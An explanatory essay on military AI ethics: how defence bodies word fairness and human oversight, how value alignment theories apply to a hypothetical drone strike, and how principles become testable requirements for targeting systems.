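# Fairness and Human Oversight as Ethical Principles for Military AI

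## Military AI, the laws of war and the published ethical principles

Military AI is the artificial intelligence that armed forces use. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, two US defence advisers, Steene and Jenks (2023), point out that the term covers payroll software and promotion screening as well as intelligence analysis and weapons. Most of the ethical argument concerns systems that help to find, choose or attack targets.

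Since 2019, several defence ministries and alliances have published ethical principles for their AI, and most of the lists include fairness and human oversight. Fairness means that a system should not treat people or groups worse without justification. Defence documents usually word it as avoiding "unintended bias". Human oversight means that people have the power to understand, direct, approve and stop a system. It is unclear whether anyone can specify these principles precisely enough to build a targeting system around them, test whether a system meets them, and enforce them when it does not. Value alignment means making a system act in accordance with a chosen standard, such as its users' instructions, the law or moral values. Even a system that satisfies both principles might fall short of human values.

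### From sensor data to an attack

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a pickup truck leaving a warehouse where an army believes its enemy stores rockets. Software can perform some or all of the steps between that video and a strike.

Sensors first collect video, radar returns and perhaps the signal of a phone inside the truck. In the identification step, software detects a vehicle in the images, follows it from frame to frame, compares it with patterns learned in training and scores how likely it is to be a rocket carrier. In the recommendation step, the truck appears on a list of proposed targets, perhaps with its location, an estimate of how many civilians are nearby and a suggested weapon. An officer then approves or rejects the proposal. If the officer approves, a crew fires.

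A decision support system works in the steps of this sequence up to the recommendation, giving people information or proposals and leaving the decision to them. An autonomous weapon system also covers the later steps. Suppose the commander had instead launched a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The commander would set the area, the hours and the type of target, and activate the weapon. Its software would then identify, select and attack the truck.

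US policy, quoted in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), similarly describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

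Autonomy in this sense does not require AI. The board notes that Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two cancelled American anti-radar drones of the 1980s, would have counted as autonomous weapons although they contained no AI, and it names Israel's Harpy and Harop munitions as deployed counterparts. Conversely, a decision support system can use the most advanced AI and be unable to fire a weapon. The line between the two kinds of system is less clear than the definitions suggest. The board concedes that people may disagree about what counts as "selection" and what is only "detection". If software ranks the truck first among fifty candidates and an officer approves it within seconds, it is hard to say whether the software or the officer selected it.

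Three phrases describe people's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack, so a munition that finds a truck sends its picture to an operator and waits. With a human *on the loop*, the munition will dive unless the operator stops it. The operator has control only under the conditions set out by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019): awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link. An operator who watches twenty munitions over a jammed radio link is nominally on the loop but lacks this control. With a human *off the loop*, nobody has any part after activation, and people influence the attack only through what they chose beforehand, such as the area, the hours and the type of target.

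A decision support system keeps a person in the loop by definition, but that person may know little about the truck and look at it only briefly. Diplomats and philosophers use the phrase "meaningful human control" for involvement that is more than nominal, though they disagree about what it requires.

### Three rules for attacks

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict whatever weapon is used. Three of its rules apply directly to the truck.

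*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at military targets. A truck is a lawful target if it is carrying rockets for the enemy, but not if it is carrying vegetables. Whether a person is a lawful target depends partly on conduct. Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and fighters gain it when they surrender, but a camera may not show that either has happened.

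Even when the target is lawful, *proportionality* forbids an attack that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. Attacking a truck that carries rockets may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a full school. There is no agreed formula for weighing rockets destroyed against civilians killed, so somebody has to judge. Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the judgment to do this in changing and unforeseen combat situations.

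*Precautions* are the steps attackers must take, where feasible, to verify the target and spare civilians. Attackers might watch the truck for another ten minutes, wait until it has left the town, choose a smaller warhead, or call off the strike if children climb into the back.

All three rules impose duties on people rather than weapons, a point the Defense Innovation Board supports with the US military's own law of war manual. The commander who sends a munition is therefore the one who obeys or breaks the rule of distinction, and to obey it responsibly the commander has to know how the software is likely to behave. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, when they acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record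 in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that an international panel of scientists warned in the UN talks of 2019 that functions based on machine learning are hard to review in this way. Austria added that each state conducts these reviews at its own discretion, so they create no common standard.

None of the three rules mentions bias. That idea entered the discussion of targeting through the ethical principles.

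### Six documents and their wording

The Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the US defence secretary, proposed in October 2019, after a year of consultations, that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The U.S. Department of Defense adopted all five principles, with changes, in February 2020 as its *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN talks take place, endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. NATO included six principles in its 2021 AI strategy, and Britain published five in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The United States drafted the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023, a list of ten measures, and invited other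 states to endorse it. Thirty-two had done so at the start of that month. A year later, roughly 60 had, according to Liivoja (2025) in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*.

| Document | On bias | On human responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | "deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people | People exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" |
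| UN guiding principles, 2019, in Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin | No mention | People retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; responsibility for development, deployment and use |
| NATO, 2021 | "Proactive steps" to "minimise any unintended bias" in applications and data sets | "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability" |
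| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Duty to "proactively mitigate the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms" | Clear human responsibility, accountability for outcomes, and defined means of human control |
| *Political Declaration*, 2023 | "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias" | "a responsible human chain of command and control"; senior officials oversee high-consequence systems |

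Steene, who worked on the Political Declaration, and Jenks trace its measure on bias directly to the American principle "Equitable" and note how close it is to NATO's. The Australian Department of Defence likewise commits itself to "individual accountability" and to design that mitigates "unintended bias". The UN list has no close equivalent, perhaps because it deals only with weapons. It makes a general call for risk assessment and mitigation, although Liivoja observes that biased data has been a persistent topic in the UN talks.

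### Why "equitable" and not "fair"

The American board acknowledged that AI researchers usually call this principle fairness. It chose "equitable" because the Department of Defense has a mantra that fights should not be fair. The department seeks an unfair advantage over any adversary, and the board reasoned that such an advantage makes war less likely.

This is a weak reason for avoiding the word. A fair fight is between two armies, whereas fairness in AI research concerns the people a system sorts. An army can have every advantage over its enemy and still owe civilians of every ethnic group the same care in identifying them. The board evidently saw the difference, since it wrote in its own explanation that systems should not "inequitably or unfairly discriminate".

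The board also expected that the principle might apply more outside combat than in it, because the department already intends to harm its adversaries where law and ethics allow. Its examples from outside combat include promotion decisions based on skewed personnel records, a hiring model that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men, and an automated formula for disability benefits in Idaho that a judge found arbitrary in 2016. In the only sentence about the battlefield, the board says the department should have systems that are "appropriately biased", so that they target certain enemy combatants more successfully and do less damage to civilians and others who should not be targets.

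Every document on the list that mentions bias uses the adjective "unintended", because some bias is necessary. A targeting system has to treat rocket carriers differently from vegetable trucks, and a tool with no bias would be useless. Steene and Jenks defend the adjective with the example of a promotion tool that deliberately favours air defence specialists or people who speak foreign languages. They suggest that unintended biases could include bias based on race, colour, national origin, religion or sex.

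The bias principle, as the United States, NATO and the Political Declaration word it, covers only unintended bias. It would not apply to a planner who deliberately instructed a system to treat every man of military age in a district as a suspect, although the law of war might well forbid the attacks that followed.

The British wording goes further. The UK ministry promises, under a heading about unintended bias, that its systems will not result in "unfair bias or discrimination", which also covers deliberate bias. *What are the UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, a training page produced in collaboration with the ministry's research laboratory, links the principle to "fairness and equality". Yet the ministry ties the promise to its strategies for diversity and inclusion, and its list of challenges describes algorithmic bias as a danger to "certain groups of users", which does not include the people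 in the truck. They are covered by a separate British principle, human-centricity, which requires respect for civilians and for the targets of military action.

In its 2020 text, the department changed the board's 2019 wording from "avoid" to "minimize" and removed the reference to harm to persons. Steene and Jenks defend "minimize" by arguing that nobody can eliminate unintended bias completely. That is true, but unless the duty to minimise bias comes with a threshold, testers have no set result at which a system fails. The UK ministry calls for "performance thresholds" throughout a system's life but does not propose any.

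### What the documents ask of people

The six documents agree that people answer for what military AI does and that machines cannot, but they differ about what exactly people answer for. The board's proposal included outcomes, which the department left out of the text it adopted. Responsibility for using a weapon arguably implies responsibility for its foreseeable results, but the American principle no longer makes this explicit, while the British one does. Only the UK ministry adds a practical check, under which the official formally responsible for a system should not accept it unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to its risks.

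The most contested point is how much human control is required. The standard in US policy is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016 the US delegation told the UN talks that it preferred the flexible word "appropriate" because the right level depends on the weapon's functions, how the operator interacts with it, the presence of civilians and the mission, and no single standard fits every case. Most states in the talks preferred the term "human control". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that in 2019 the US delegation insisted on removing this term as a stand-alone phrase from the group's final report, and it was removed. The guiding principle on "human–machine interaction" from the same year requires the interaction to ensure compliance with the law, but leaves its form open and allows it to occur at various stages of a weapon's life.

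None of the six documents requires a person to approve each attack. The UK ministry, the most candid about this, rejects weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but says that rigorous control does not always require real-time supervision and that people can also exercise control by setting a system's operational parameters in advance. Its example is a warship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where defensive weapons may have to fire faster than a human could react. The example is persuasive for missiles over open sea, but far less so for a pickup truck in a town, where it may take longer to establish who is inside and a mistake kills civilians.

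The Political Declaration approaches oversight through institutions. It calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, and for the people who use a system to be trained in its limits, so that they can make judgments suited to the context and resist automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is a fault in the user, unlike the "unintended bias" covered by another of the declaration's measures, which is a fault in the system.

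### Principles without legal force

All of these texts offer guidance that is not legally binding. Liivoja adds that the word "ethical" in their titles does not refer to any coherent ethical theory, and that some of the principles are closer to prudence than to ethics. The principles can still shape what an organisation does. NATO reaffirmed its six principles in 2024 and applies them to autonomous systems, and the UK Ministry of Defence has reported on how its branches put the British principles into practice. But a government can revise its principles at any time, and the United States changed its policy in 2026.

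A treaty would be harder to abandon, but states have not agreed to negotiate one. The chair of the UN expert group told the committee preparing the review conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. The conference met in Geneva in November. According to the legal news service JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The expert group will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to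 make it binding.

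## What value alignment means for a weapon system

Aligning a weapon with human values requires somebody to choose a standard and engineers to make the system follow it reliably. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the choice cannot wait until the engineers have finished, because their methods may affect which values they can build in. Many learning systems maximise a numerical score, which suits moral theories on which people should produce as much good as possible. It suits rights less well, because they forbid some acts however much good those acts would do. The law of war includes both a flat prohibition (distinction) and a rule that requires weighing (proportionality).

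### One strike request and six standards

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, lists six things designers could align an AI system with: a user's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests, and moral values. Gabriel mostly discusses one person directing one system. A hypothetical strike request shows how far the six can differ in war.

A commander orders an autonomous weapon system, a drone carrying one large bomb and one small one, to destroy a white pickup truck loaded with six rockets. The commander wants to stop the rockets from reaching a launcher within range of a town on the commander's side. Before the drone arrives, the crew unloads the rockets into a courtyard where three families live, and a farmer drives the empty truck away. In this example, the drone's software detects all of this correctly, so the only open question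 is what the drone should do.

If designers align the drone with the commander's *instructions*, it follows the truck and kills the farmer, and the rockets remain intact. Gabriel illustrates this literalism with a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The program circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race.

Alignment with *expressed intentions* produces a more useful weapon. The drone ignores the truck, because the commander's real concern was the rockets, and immediately drops the large bomb on the courtyard. But Gabriel warns that an intention can be misinformed or unethical. A person directing a very fast system may also have formed no intention about the situation it encounters, just as this commander never considered a courtyard full of families.

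A drone aligned with *revealed preferences* would infer what the commander wants from past decisions. Suppose the commander has approved forty strikes on buildings, nearly all at night and all with the largest bomb available. The drone would wait until night, when families are asleep at home, and use the largest bomb. Yet the commander may have struck at night only because aircraft were free then. Gabriel notes that many different goals can explain the same behaviour, that emergencies are too rare to leave much of a record, and that some preferences are malicious.

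*Ideal preferences* are those the commander would have if rational and fully informed. Suppose the crew plans to carry the six rockets at dusk to a launcher that already holds twenty more. A commander who knew this would probably hold fire, follow the crew and destroy everything together. Information improves the commander's choice of means here, but it does not correct bad aims, and it would help a commander who wanted to terrorise the district do so more effectively.

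Gabriel's fifth standard, *interests*, means what is objectively good for someone. The three families have an interest in the courtyard not being bombed. The townespeople within range of the launcher have an equally serious interest in having the rockets destroyed, and the commander has an interest in avoiding a war crimes trial. The drone would not attack the courtyard if it served only the families, but might attack immediately if it served only the townspeople. Gabriel concedes that interests alone cannot settle such conflicts, because designers also need principles for deciding whose interests count and how to trade them off.

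The remaining option is to align the system with *values*, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. The law of war is the obvious candidate. It would prohibit attacking the truck, which no longer serves a military purpose, and permit an attack on the rockets if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. It would also require feasible precautions, such as using the small bomb while the families were out. The law therefore permits some deaths that are against the families' interests. Other values would lead to different decisions. A rule against ever knowingly killing a bystander would prohibit the attack if one child stayed behind, whereas a rule to save the most lives might favour the large bomb.

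Gabriel prefers values to the other five because moral principles can combine them, leaving people free to direct a system within fixed limits. Armies already work roughly this way, since soldiers must obey orders unless they are clearly unlawful. But Gabriel also suggests, as a rough condition for acceptable AI, that it should not act against human interests, and a weapon is designed to act against some people's interests. Aligning a weapon with moral values therefore requires an account of whom it may harm and why.

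### Whose values count

Relying on the operator's values has one practical advantage, since the operator is present and can respond to events. But operators can be frightened, vengeful or badly informed, and armies write rules of engagement partly to restrain them. The state has a better claim to decide, at least in a democracy, where the armed forces act for the public. That claim weakens when the state uses the weapon on people outside that public. Gabriel denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to determine how AI is used, and points out that oppressive practices can have wide support at home.

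The law of war has a broader basis and even refers directly to humanity's moral views. Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect civilians where no specific rule does. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that public opposition already shows a conflict with this clause. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) connects the clause with proposals for AI that acts on society's combined ethical views, and accepts researcher Seth Baum's reply that such proposals leave the difficult decisions with the designers, who still have to decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them.

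An army can consider the moral claims of the people it attacks without counting all their preferences. These people have the most at stake but no say in the decision. The army cannot let the rocket crew vote on whether to bomb the rockets, because the crew would oppose it. It can still ask what it owes the crew, such as the chance to surrender, and what it owes their families, who have threatened nobody.

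### Walzer and McMahan on the equality of soldiers

Just war theory, the branch of philosophy about when war and killing in war are justified, does not provide a settled standard for weapons. Its best-known living authors disagree about something as basic as whether soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill.

Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that an invading soldier who obeys the rules of combat does no wrong by killing defenders, even when the invasion is unjust. His reasons were that soldiers threaten one another and that most fight because their state has conscripted or persuaded them. He placed the blame for an unjust invasion on the leaders who ordered it.

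Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), rejected this moral equality. A police officer who aims at a murderer poses a threat, but that does not give the murderer a right to shoot the officer. In McMahan's view, a soldier who defends a country against unjust invasion has likewise done nothing to lose the right to life, so an invader who kills that soldier commits a serious wrong, even while obeying every rule of war. Walzer replied that McMahan had described individual responsibility as it would be if war were a peacetime activity. Walzer thinks a morality for war has to start from the fact that soldiers act under coercion and with poor information.

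The two theories would require different weapons. On Walzer's view, the drone must be able to tell who is fighting, and the same test works for either side. On McMahan's view, its designers must first settle whether the commander's own war is just. If it is unjust, a morally aligned drone would block almost every attack on enemy soldiers. In a just war, the responsibility of each member of the rocket crew would also matter, and a teenager conscripted at gunpoint might be less morally liable to be attacked than a volunteer. No sensor can measure that responsibility, and a government convinced of its own cause is unlikely to buy a weapon that might block its attacks.

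McMahan nonetheless accepts that the law should, for now, treat both sides alike. Almost every army believes its cause is just, no court can settle the matter during the fighting, and soldiers who faced punishment just for taking part would have less reason to surrender. So on McMahan's account, a drone could follow the law perfectly and still be used to commit grave wrongs. Both philosophers would still condemn a deliberate attack on the families, and Gabriel's proposal depends on this kind of limited agreement.

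### Principles that enemies could endorse

Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all regard as fair, rather than trying to identify the true moral theory. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality, so designers who built one doctrine into powerful systems would be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles, but none was devised for enemies at war, who are a hard test for all three.

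One way is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Enemies share some principles in this sense, since every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. One government may protect prisoners out of religious conviction and another because it wants its own prisoners back. But agreement on words can hide disagreement about their meaning. Two armies can both endorse proportionality and disagree completely about the courtyard. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on justice and fairness, among other principles, but "substantive divergence" over how to interpret and apply them.

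Gabriel also adapts the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing their beliefs or position in society. Here they would not know whether they were the commander, one of the rocket crew, a child in the courtyard or a town resident. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI that is safe, to rule out actions that benefit nobody and, more tentatively, to value opportunities for human control. They would probably also want the drone to verify its target and use the smaller bomb. It is less clear how many deaths in the courtyard they would accept to protect the town, because that depends on how many people are at risk and how cautious the choosers are. Some might prefer a world without such weapons.

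The remaining way to choose principles is to vote or to combine people's preferences. Gabriel values voting because it can make principles legitimate as well as reasonable, but it requires agreement on who votes. In the UN talks the voters are states, so the families are represented only by their government, which may itself be storing rockets in their courtyard.

Enemies could therefore endorse some principles, but probably only those that bind both sides equally and benefit each, such as sparing prisoners, the wounded and civilians who take no part in the fighting. This favours symmetrical rules of the kind Walzer defends, even if McMahan is right about the underlying morality. The agreement would also be fragile. Gabriel wants principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice, but an army cannot inspect its enemy's secret software, and each side may suspect the other of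 cheating.

### Value sensitive design, step by step

Value sensitive design is the method researchers most often propose for building moral values into weapons. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it for computer systems in the 1990s, on the premise that technology is not morally neutral. Boshuijzen-van Burken illustrates this premise with firearms. A safety catch that the user must release separately causes a short delay before firing. Some pistols have the safety built into the trigger instead, which still helps prevent accidental shots but removes the delay. This design can make the user safer while putting the target at greater risk.

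The method would begin by listing everyone the drone affects. Direct stakeholders, such as the commander and the operator, interact with the system. Indirect stakeholders, including the families, the farmer, the rocket crew and the townspeople, do not use it but are affected by it.

Researchers would then use interviews, surveys or group discussions to find out what these people value. Operators might name reliability, and the families might name their children's safety. The designers would turn each value into a norm, a rule for conduct. The children's safety could become a rule that the drone must check for civilians before it releases a bomb. The designers would then turn the norm into requirements that engineers can build and test, such as a thermal camera, a minimum observation time and a limit on how often the software may overlook a person. They would build a prototype, test it and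 repeat the process.

The method reveals choices that engineers might otherwise make without discussion, but someone still has to decide whether the drone must watch for two minutes or twenty. A longer wait protects the families but also gives the rocket crew time to leave.

Umbrello (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, proposed using the method to design autonomous weapons around the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Umbrello described the stakeholders as "primarily military" and promised greater public acceptance of the weapons. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that military values are a poor basis for public acceptance, and that treating ethics as rules added to the software overlooks the values already built into a weapon's sensors and error thresholds.

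Umbrello (2021) went further in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, translating the principle of distinction into engineering features. The framework combines distinction with values from AI ethics, including nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and explicability (people can understand the system and hold someone accountable for it).

| Value combined with distinction | Norm | Design requirements |
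|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | Test the system in ways it could fail, and deploy it in small steps | Model validation, attempts to fool the system, monitoring for declining performance |
| Explicability | Give explanations that suit the people receiving them | Tools that explain predictions, and an interface for challenging them |
| Respect for human autonomy | Let people intervene in ways that suit their needs | Manual override or "kill switch", both on site and remote |

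Few other proposals for autonomous weapons are this detailed, but these features are generic. Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel had already applied the same scheme to a coronavirus contact-tracing app. The table doesn't limit how often the drone may mistake the farmer for a member of the rocket crew. Umbrello suggests that designers of aerial weapons may not need to make distinction a technical priority, because commanders deal with it when they plan a mission. But the farmer took the wheel after the planning was over, so it would have done little to protect him.

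According to Boshuijzen-van Burken, the Dutch army officer Ilse Verdiesen was the first to suggest the method for autonomous weapons and concentrated on finding out what people value. Verdiesen and colleagues surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians and identified blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety as important. Boshuijzen-van Burken points out that several of these are not values. The survey's scenario, a fast car approaching from behind a mountain range, may also have affected the answers, since it could remind soldiers of real danger but seem remote to most Dutch civilians. Verdiesen and Virginia Dignum later asked two small panels of experts to rank a system's possible responses to armed people hiding near soldiers who were clearing a road. The panels found it most acceptable for the system only to warn the soldiers.

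*Value Sensitive Design meets Participatory Value Evaluation for autonomous systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit et al., 2023) combined a stakeholder discussion with a survey of 1,980 members of the Australian public. Respondents had a limited budget for improving a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs, so they had to choose between values they might otherwise all have called important. For the drone, 28 per cent bought human-assisted decision making, while 40 per cent bought video recordings of the bombings and 32 per cent bought extra battery power. Many respondents evidently cared about reliability and evidence at least as much as about human involvement in the decision.

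None of these studies set out to recruit people from places where an army might use the weapons. This is a serious failing by the method's own standard. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) explain in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that its techniques emphasise the perspectives of people significantly affected by a technology, and the people most affected by a weapon are those it is used against. Boshuijzen-van Burken also reports a general criticism by Jacobs and Huldtgren that, without an explicit ethical commitment, the method can let a majority of stakeholders impose severe harm on a minority. A panel drawn only from the attacking side is an extreme case of this problem because it excludes the people who would be harmed.

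Wider consultation is difficult in practice because weapon designs are secret, procurement is too slow and rigid for repeated redesign, and an army may not know where it will fight next. Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests discussing hypothetical systems and keeping groups apart to protect secrets. Designers could use the same approach with refugees or civilians who have survived air strikes elsewhere. These people would be imperfect substitutes for the three families, but they would know far more about living under attack than an online panel of Australians. Boshuijzen-van Burken also recommends looking for values in the published principles of NATO and the American, British and Australian defence bodies, but designers would mostly find the armed forces' own views there.

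It is also unclear whether anyone has applied the full method to a real weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken found no published account of the complete process for any autonomous system, though developers may have used it without publishing their work.

### Aligning the organisation

Even a well-designed drone would depend on the intelligence reports, deadlines and orders around it. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020) argue for aligning the whole arrangement of people, technology and procedures. These researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, recommend mapping the chain of decisions through an organisation and asking how an error or change at one point affects the rest.

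Two civilian cases support the argument. In a child welfare service, a new algorithm assessed risk more accurately than the existing process, but caseworkers overrode it more often than its performance justified. In simulations of policing, an algorithm that appeared fair sent patrols to places where police had already recorded crime. The patrols then recorded more crime there, so the algorithm sent more patrols. In either case, an audit that examined only the algorithm could have missed the problem.

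A targeting organisation plausibly has similar weaknesses. If analysts direct most of their surveillance at one district, they will find more suspects there, and their findings will seem to justify further surveillance. Boshuijzen-van Burken cites Merel Ekelhof's study of F-16 operations, in which pilots relied on others to check beforehand that a target was lawful. Such a pilot might follow the rules exactly and still bomb the wrong building because of a mistake made days earlier, and replacing the pilot with perfectly aligned software would not correct that mistake.

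On the wider view, responsibility can become harder to locate as more people share it. Umbrello treats the armed forces and their suppliers as a collective agent that can exercise meaningful human control over a weapon, and concludes that greater autonomy in the weapon need not reduce that control. This conclusion is convincing only if identifiable people inside the collective have the knowledge and authority to stop an attack. Osoba and colleagues leave open which values an organisation should follow, and doubt that any single controlling value exists for all its stakeholders.

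Their approach widens the range of remedies. Designers who look only at the drone will try to improve its camera or software, but an army that examined its whole targeting process could also investigate the strike, compensate the families and change the planning rules that let it send a drone after a truck without checking whether the rockets were still inside.

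## How armed forces turn principles into requirements, and how principles lose force

An ethical principle can change what a targeting organisation does only once somebody has turned it into a requirement precise enough for engineers to build to and staff to check. Testers then measure the system against the requirement and record the result, and a named person accepts the remaining risk.

### From "minimize unintended bias" to a signature

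Suppose an army has promised to "minimize unintended bias" and wants to buy an image classifier that picks out military trucks in drone video. The developers trained it mostly on footage of deserts, so it may mistake civilian vehicles for military trucks more often in other places. A civilian driving a van through a town would then be more likely to end up on a target list than one driving the same van through a desert.

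The army's engineers turn this concern into a requirement that the classifier flag no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military trucks in each of three settings, desert, farmland and town. Testers run it on 2,000 civilian vehicles from each setting, using video that was not used to train it. In this invented example, they get the following results.

| Setting | Civilian vehicles tested | Wrongly flagged | Rate | Result |
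|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | Pass |
| Farmland | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | Pass |
| Town | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% | Fail |
| All settings | 6,000 | 150 | 2.5% | No limit set |

The classifier fails in towns. It would have passed a requirement that only limited the overall rate to 3 per cent, because its better results elsewhere would have offset the bad one. The size of the test matters too. If the testers had used only 50 vehicles from towns, a classifier that wrongly flags 5 per cent of such vehicles would have had more than a one-in-four chance of passing by making at most one mistake.

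The testers record the results, the footage they used and the software version, since a retrained version may make different mistakes. They send the record to the official responsible for the system, who can pay for more footage of towns, reject the classifier or restrict its use. If the official approves it for use everywhere except towns, they accept that it will wrongly flag about 150 vehicles in a farming district with 10,000 civilian vehicles. If the army later bombs one of those vehicles, investigators can find out who knew the error rate and what they did about it.

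Somebody chose the 2 per cent figure, which is not in the principle. Somebody also chose to compare landscapes rather than, for instance, the kinds of vehicle that different ethnic groups tend to drive.

### The guides that armed forces wrote

The US Department of Defense produced much of the early guidance on making these choices. Its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) has six tenets, described in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024). The tenets cover governance, the trust of the people who use a system in combat, development and purchasing, checking requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and the workforce. Under each tenet, the pathway lists tasks, names the offices responsible for them and estimates when they will be finished. One task is to audit a system's data when assessing its design. In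 the classifier example, such an audit might have revealed the shortage of town footage before testing.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) led the work. The office described its job on its web page *Responsible AI* as turning the department's commitment into policy, tools and training. Its responsible AI toolkit, published in 2023, is meant to help project teams find and record ethical risks as they build a system.

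The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, published worksheets in 2021 with questions for planning, development and deployment. One question is whether the team has clearly defined its tasks. Blanchard and colleagues object that the worksheets give no criteria for a good answer. An Australian method from 2020 comes closer to naming a responsible person. Its risk matrix lists the action a team will take on each ethical issue, the timeline and the party responsible. Contractors on riskier projects must also supply a legal and ethical plan.

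Britain's main instrument is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It gives designated senior officers responsibility for AI ethics and requires assessments of ethical risk. This strengthens the end of the process, when someone records the risk and someone takes responsibility for it. But the project team still has to find and defend a number like 2 per cent, because appointing an officer does not produce one.

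### Five choices behind every guide

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, whose research the UK Ministry of Defence funded, argue that the people who write such a guide are already making ethical decisions, often without noticing. The researchers identify five choices that each involve a trade-off.

The first decision is how finely to divide a system's life into stages. Under a guide with only three stages, such as design, development and deployment, staff might check the classifier before the army buys it but not when the army moves it from the desert to a town. With dozens of stages, staff would have to apply every principle again at each one, and the guide would soon be out of date as developers changed how they build AI. Allies that divide the process differently will also struggle to rely on one another's checks.

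Writers also have to decide whom to involve and how. They can ask people about their interests and leave the analysis to experts, or let those people help reach the conclusions. The second approach suits systems that affect many groups in different ways, but it becomes harder as more groups join. Participants also need information that armed forces may want to keep secret.

A guide can use accountability to make staff comply with a standard, report what they did, submit to examination by others, or face consequences for their conduct. These aims require different tools. An audit before deployment might keep the classifier out of towns, whereas a report published after a strike would mainly help outsiders understand and challenge what happened.

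Auditing involves a similar choice between numbers and judgment. The table above shows one common measure, accuracy for each subgroup. Blanchard and colleagues accept that such measures help people anticipate what a system will do, but warn that staff may focus on meeting the measure and lose sight of the harm it stands for. An internal auditor will probably have better access to the system but is less independent than an external one.

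An army also has to decide what to disclose. It can reveal how a system works, or how and why people built it that way. Where secrecy prevents either, Blanchard and colleagues suggest publishing the criteria for deciding what stays secret. An army could meet this modest demand without telling an enemy anything about its sensors.

Armed forces also face a trade-off, common to every field, between detailed guidance for one use and general guidance that staff can apply repeatedly. The MARC framework, published in 2025, argues for detailed guidance, with assessments specific to the context in which armed forces use a system. For example, a 5 per cent error rate in a vehicle classifier might be harmless if the army only wants to estimate traffic on a road, but disastrous if each flagged vehicle goes on a list of proposed targets. General guidance is still useful for deciding which systems justify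 the expense of a detailed assessment.

### Whether anyone can fail a principle

A common objection is that AI principles are so vague that no one can fail to meet them. Blanchard and colleagues cite Munn, who calls such principles "meaningless", "isolated" and "toothless". They also cite a study by McNamara and colleagues, in which software engineering students and professional developers who had read a code of ethics gave survey answers that did not differ significantly from those of participants who had not. This is good evidence that handing people a code achieves little, but weaker evidence about codes backed by tests and signatures, which the study did not examine.

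The requirement to "minimize unintended bias" is hard to fail because it sets no threshold. The developers of the classifier could argue that 5 per cent was the lowest rate they could achieve in towns. But the American principle also requires "deliberate steps", and a team that never compared the classifier's results in towns and deserts would not have taken any.

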